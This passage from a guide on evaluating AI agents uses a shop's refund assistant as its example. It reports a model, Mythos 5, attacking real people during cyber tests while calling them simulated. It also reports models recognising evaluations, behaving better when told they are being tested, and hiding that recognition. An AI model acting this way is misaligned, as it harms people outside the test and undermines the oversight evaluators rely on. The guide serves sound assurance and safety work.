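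These tests ran under permissive conditions, so they are a poor guide to how often a shop's assistant would misbehave, but they show that testing an agent can harm people outside the test. After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October 1 it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests in real time and reassessed how it designs them. AISI then resumed most of its evaluations.

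The shop can take simpler precautions of the same kind. Its test system should have no working connection to the payment provider, the email server or the warehouse. The team should also search the traces for attempts to reach anything outside the test, even when the refund was correct.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later recreated the test in simulation to study what went wrong, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for believing this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree. The researchers advise evaluators to take bad behaviour in a test seriously even if the model describes the situation as simulated in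 its reasoning.

### Models that recognise tests

Mythos 5 treated real people as part of a test. The opposite risk is that a model recognises a test and behaves better than it would in use. AISI's figures suggest that this recognition is becoming more common. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research group IAPS, reports AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. More recently, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

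These percentages come from different tests, so they don't show a trend. A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave exactly as it would otherwise. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested directly for a change in behaviour in an environment that tempts models to take a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, with one added line in one environment, and calls the result very tentative.

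Models can also do worse in an evaluation than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evals and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the evals. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the eval was testing.

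In a follow-up experiment, telling the agent that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its score. Telling it the correct objective raised the score substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered the score. This may help explain peralice's result, since the added line mentioned agent behaviour, which gave Fable 5.2 a hint about the objective.

A team therefore can't correct its safety scores by subtracting a fixed amount. More test cases don't help either, because they reduce noise but not this kind of bias. Apollo Research (2026), an independent evaluator, warns that the problem may also get harder to detect, because more capable models are likely to be better at hiding that they have recognised a test.

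Test orders for "Jane Test" at "1 Example Street" are easy to recognise as tests, so the shop's team should give its test customers ordinary names and histories. It can also compare test results with live ones for the same kind of request. If the assistant breaks the returns rule in 1% of test conversations and 4% of similar live ones, the team should trust the live figure and find out why the two figures differ.

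### What stronger assurance adds

When a failure would have serious consequences, teams need more evidence than a pass rate. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company judges its models' behaviour using fixed evals for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It also explains where each method falls short.

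A team can begin with a hazard analysis, a method that engineers have long used for aircraft and chemical plants. An error analysis starts from outputs and finds the failures in them. A hazard analysis starts from a harm and works backwards to the ways it could happen, including ways that have never occurred. The shop's might look like this:

| Harm | How it could happen | What prevents it | Evidence |
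|---|---|---|---|
| The shop pays the wrong person | A thief gives someone else's order number | Money goes only to the original payment method | Tests of the payment code |
| The assistant reveals an address | A stranger asks where an order went | The assistant can't retrieve full addresses | Inspection of what the order tool returns |
| A customer gets burned | The assistant treats a smoking battery as an ordinary return | Certain words trigger a safety message and a handoff | Tests written with a product safety expert |
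| Staff don't notice a fault for days | It affects only one type of order | Separate alerts for each type | A drill with a deliberate fault |

The third column matters most, because a limit built into the software protects customers even when the model misbehaves. It also needs much less testing. Suppose the assistant never attempts a second refund for the same order in 300 test conversations, so it probably does so less than 1% of the time. In another 300 tests, the payment code blocks every attempted second refund, so it probably lets through less than 1% of them. Together, these results support the claim, with at least 90% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations end in a second refund. Testing the whole product would take about 23,000 conversations without a second refund to support the same claim. The smaller tests are enough only if the attempts used to test the code resemble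 the ones the assistant makes.

A cap on total refunds limits losses further. If the code stops the assistant from paying out more than $5,000 a day, the shop can't lose more than that through refunds in a day, even if every eval was wrong. However, some honest customers will have to wait for their refunds on a busy day.

In adversarial testing, or red teaming, testers look for ways around these limits. Anthropic does some of this work by having one model hold long, hostile conversations with its own models. The shop could pay a security firm to try to get an undeserved refund from the test system. If the firm fails after a week, the shop knows that one skilled team couldn't do it in that time, which is useful but doesn't give the system's failure rate.

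Human review works best for a small number of expensive decisions. If 20 of the shop's 400 daily refund and cancellation conversations involve more than $100, an employee can check those 20 carefully. An employee who had to approve all 400 would probably start approving them with little scrutiny. The shop can measure how well review works by occasionally submitting bad refund requests from a test account and counting how many the reviewer catches.

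Both companies discussed above reported on their own failures, and outsiders can't check most of the details. Independent evaluators have less reason to be lenient, but they need enough access to find problems. The reporting on the Mythos 5 incident is a better model, because AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on the same day and readers can compare them. The shop's security firm should see the traces and the code, and report to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date.

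Incident reporting lets other organizations learn from a failure. AISI discovered its incident on July 28 and published a report on August 4, which let other teams that run agents check their own test systems for the same weakness. The shop's staff should also report near misses internally, such as a wrong refund that the payment code blocked, because each one shows that the assistant still attempts the wrong action.

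A safety case brings this evidence together in a written argument that a product is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power have relied on safety cases for decades. The shop might claim that the assistant will cause no more than $10,000 a year in wrongful refunds. It would divide this into smaller claims about stolen order numbers, repeated refunds and attacks, give the evidence for each, and list its assumptions, such as that nobody will raise the daily cap. The $5,000 cap alone can't support the claim, because two days of wrongful refunds at the cap would total $10,000. The shop would also need to show how quickly staff would notice a problem and turn off the refund tool.

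People who write a safety case usually want the product to go ahead, so someone else should try to refute the case. The writers also have to update it when the product changes. If the shop switches models, it can probably keep its evidence about the payment code, but it has to retest how the assistant responds to attacks.

### What the law and official guidance ask

The EU AI Act requires part of this work for some products. Under the Act, a company that builds a system on someone else's model and offers it under its own name is normally the system's provider. If the system is high-risk, as many hiring and credit-scoring tools are, the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, keep logs, make human oversight possible and report serious incidents.

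The shop's assistant wouldn't normally count as high-risk. The builder's main duty under the Act would be to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. The Act's duties take effect in stages, so the builder has to check which ones already apply.

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions. Evals belong mostly to the one called "measure." The others are understanding the context and its risks, dealing with those risks, and deciding who in the organization is responsible.

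### When routine evals are enough

A team could reasonably object that most products don't need any of this. If 1% of the shop's replies are curt, and each costs $1 in lost goodwill, the shop loses $20 a day. Reading 300,000 conversations to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take someone 5,000 hours, which wouldn't be worth it for curt replies. A modest eval set, a weekly read through some traces and an easy way to go back to the previous version are enough for a risk of this size.

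The stakes vary widely among the products in van der Maden's interviews. One generates personalized maths stories for children, and a dull story does little harm because a teacher can skip it. The informal checks that van der Maden and colleagues defend are reasonable for a product like this, but it would be reckless to rely on them for the system that transcribes clinical conversations.

Teams have to decide which kind of product they have, and the answer can change without anyone deciding to change it. OpenAI admitted after the sycophancy release that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this hadn't been a main focus of its safety work. The shop's assistant began as a prototype that answered questions about the returns policy. The worst it could do then was give a wrong answer, but once it could issue refunds, a mistake could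 cost money. The shop should therefore repeat its hazard analysis before it connects a new tool, and whenever the specialist notices customers using the assistant for something new.
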